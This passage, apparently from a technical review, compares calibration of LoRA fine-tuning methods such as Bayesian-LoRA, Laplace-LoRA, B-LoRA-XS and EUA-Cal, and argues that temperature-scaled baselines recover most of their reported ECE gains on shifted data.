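Methods differ in how they find the distribution. Laplace-LoRA (2024) trains LoRA as usual, then uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the weights could move without fitting the data much worse. BLoB learns the distribution during training. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also learns it during training, but through a much smaller matrix that controls each LoRA factor, which adds only about 0.4 million parameters.

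Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They tested it on two other sets of science questions, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, and on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. Theirs is one of the more informative comparisons on shifted text because it includes a temperature-scaled LoRA baseline. The shifted columns below are averages over the six test datasets.

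| Method | In-domain accuracy | In-domain ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 77.7 | 9.8 | 52.4 | 30.0 |
| LoRA with temperature scaling | 77.7 | 7.2 | 53.0 | 14.7 |
| BLoB | 81.5 | 3.8 | 52.6 | 15.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.1 | 3.5 | 53.1 | 12.9 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6 | 5.7 | 53.5 | 12.4 |

On shifted data, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE is 17.6 points lower than plain LoRA's but only 2.4 points lower than temperature-scaled LoRA's. Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, therefore removes about seven-eighths of the advantage. Average accuracy is nearly equal across the methods, so it explains little of either gap.

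Bayesian-LoRA's remaining ECE lead over the scaled baseline varies by dataset. The lead is 1.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 on ARC-Easy, where the accuracy lead is larger. On engineering, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE is 4.3 points worse and its accuracy is 7 points lower. Its largest ECE lead is 6.2 points on law, where accuracy is almost equal. But the scaled baseline's ECE on law had a standard deviation of 5.8 points over three training runs, so even this lead is uncertain.

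The scaled LoRA baseline is 3 points more accurate than plain LoRA on engineering, which scaling alone can't explain, so the two rows must come from different trained models. Its in-domain ECE of 7.2 after scaling is also high, and a better-fitted temperature might improve calibration on the shifted sets too. Lin and colleagues did not apply a temperature to the Bayesian models, so only the baseline was recalibrated. We don't know whether Bayesian-LoRA is overconfident or underconfident in-domain, so recalibrating it could help or hurt it under shift.

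Laplace-LoRA does not change LoRA's training, yet its average ECE is within half a point of Bayesian-LoRA's. Most of the calibration benefit is therefore available after training, with or without a Bayesian method.

In the in-domain results for Bayesian-LoRA, the size of the calibration gain depends heavily on the baseline. The abstract reports a reduction in ECE of up to 84%, which is the drop from 30.8 points to 4.9 on WinoGrande-S, a small training set of pronoun puzzles. Compared with temperature-scaled LoRA, which had an ECE of 12.8 points, the reduction is 62%. On ARC-Challenge, temperature-scaled LoRA had half the ECE of Bayesian-LoRA, 4.6 points against 9.2.

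Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, write the weight update as $ARB$, compute $A$ and $B$ once from the pretrained weights, and learn a distribution only over the small square matrix $R$. On four GLUE tasks, their method, B-LoRA-XS, had lower in-domain ECE than LoRA with far fewer parameters. The other baselines were LoRA-XS, a smaller deterministic version of LoRA, and LoRA-SWAG, a Bayesian version. None of the baselines used temperature scaling.

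Their tests on other data show how lower confidence can be mistaken for the ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs. They trained models to judge grammar, then tested them on sentences from two unrelated tasks. These sentences have no grammar labels, so accuracy and ECE can't be computed. Instead, they measured the entropy of the predictions, which is 0 for complete certainty and 0.69 for an even split between two answers. They also used AUROC (0.5 is chance) to measure how well uncertainty separated the unrelated sentences from grammar examples.

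| Method | Entropy, MRPC sentences | Entropy, SST-2 sentences | AUROC, MRPC | AUROC, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| LoRA-XS | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| LoRA-SWAG | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| B-LoRA-XS | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

LoRA-SWAG is far less certain than LoRA about the unrelated sentences, but it separates them from the grammar examples it trained on slightly worse than chance. It must therefore be just as uncertain about those examples. B-LoRA-XS has almost the same entropy on the unrelated sentences and separates them much better. On SST-2 sentences, its AUROC is still no higher than plain LoRA's, and the deterministic LoRA-XS has the highest.

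### Anchoring Llama to its early predictions

Xie and colleagues, who found that calibration is best early in fine-tuning, used that finding to design Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration (EUA-Cal). It saves an early copy of the model and adds two penalties to the usual loss. One penalises differences between the current probabilities and the early copy's. The other does the same with probabilities based on how close each example lies to the average features of each class in the early copy. For language models, the early copy is either the pretrained model itself or one saved after 5 to 15 training steps. In practice this resembles the joint training of He and colleagues, since both keep the model close to its behaviour before fine-tuning.

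In-domain, on ARC-Easy, EUA-Cal lowered Llama3-8B's ECE from 6.5 points to 1.7 with the same accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, using a late copy of the model as the anchor raised ECE from 3.6 points to 9.7, with accuracy within a point. Xie and colleagues also tested the ARC-Easy models on three other sets of multiple-choice questions, and compared EUA-Cal with eleven alternatives. Accuracy is nearly equal in the comparison with standard fine-tuning, but they did not fit a temperature on in-domain data for any method. They cite evidence that calibrators fitted this way work poorly under shift. If so, this baseline would have been easy to beat, and including it would have strengthened their case.

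Their figures allow a rough estimate of what it would have shown. The estimate assumes that each model is overconfident in every bin, so that its mean confidence is accuracy plus ECE, and that every answer is a two-way choice with the same confidence. Matching confidence to accuracy on ARC-Easy then takes a temperature of about 2.0 for standard fine-tuning and 1.1 for EUA-Cal. The last column applies those temperatures to the shifted data, with the standard model first in each cell.

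| Shifted data | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Estimated confidence gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 79.8 / 77.6 | 18.3 / 9.3 | 8.2 / 7.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 92.4 / 92.2 | 6.7 / 2.5 | −0.6 / 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1 / 73.1 | 25.4 / 12.5 | 14.5 / 10.2 |

On this estimate, EUA-Cal's lead shrinks from 9.0 points to about 1 on ARC-Challenge, disappears on SciQ and falls from 12.9 to about 4 on CommonsenseQA. In its favour, it leads on ARC-Challenge despite lower accuracy. The estimate could be several points off, because real models spread their confidence unevenly. Still, it appears that a single temperature could provide about two-thirds or more of the advantage on each dataset.

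Label smoothing, one of the alternatives, lowered ECE on ARC-Easy from 6.5 to 3.8 points. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered mean confidence by about 3 points, judging by accuracy plus ECE, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so its ECE was slightly higher than that of standard fine-tuning.

Some rankings among the alternatives also depend on how predictions are binned. Xie and colleagues report ECE with 20 equal-width bins and a version with equal-mass bins. They test IB-EDL, a method that trains the model to report how much evidence supports each answer. After fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, IB-EDL and EUA-Cal had similar in-domain error with equal-width bins (4.0 and 3.6 points), but with equal-mass bins EUA-Cal had less than half the error of IB-EDL (4.2 versus 10.0 points).
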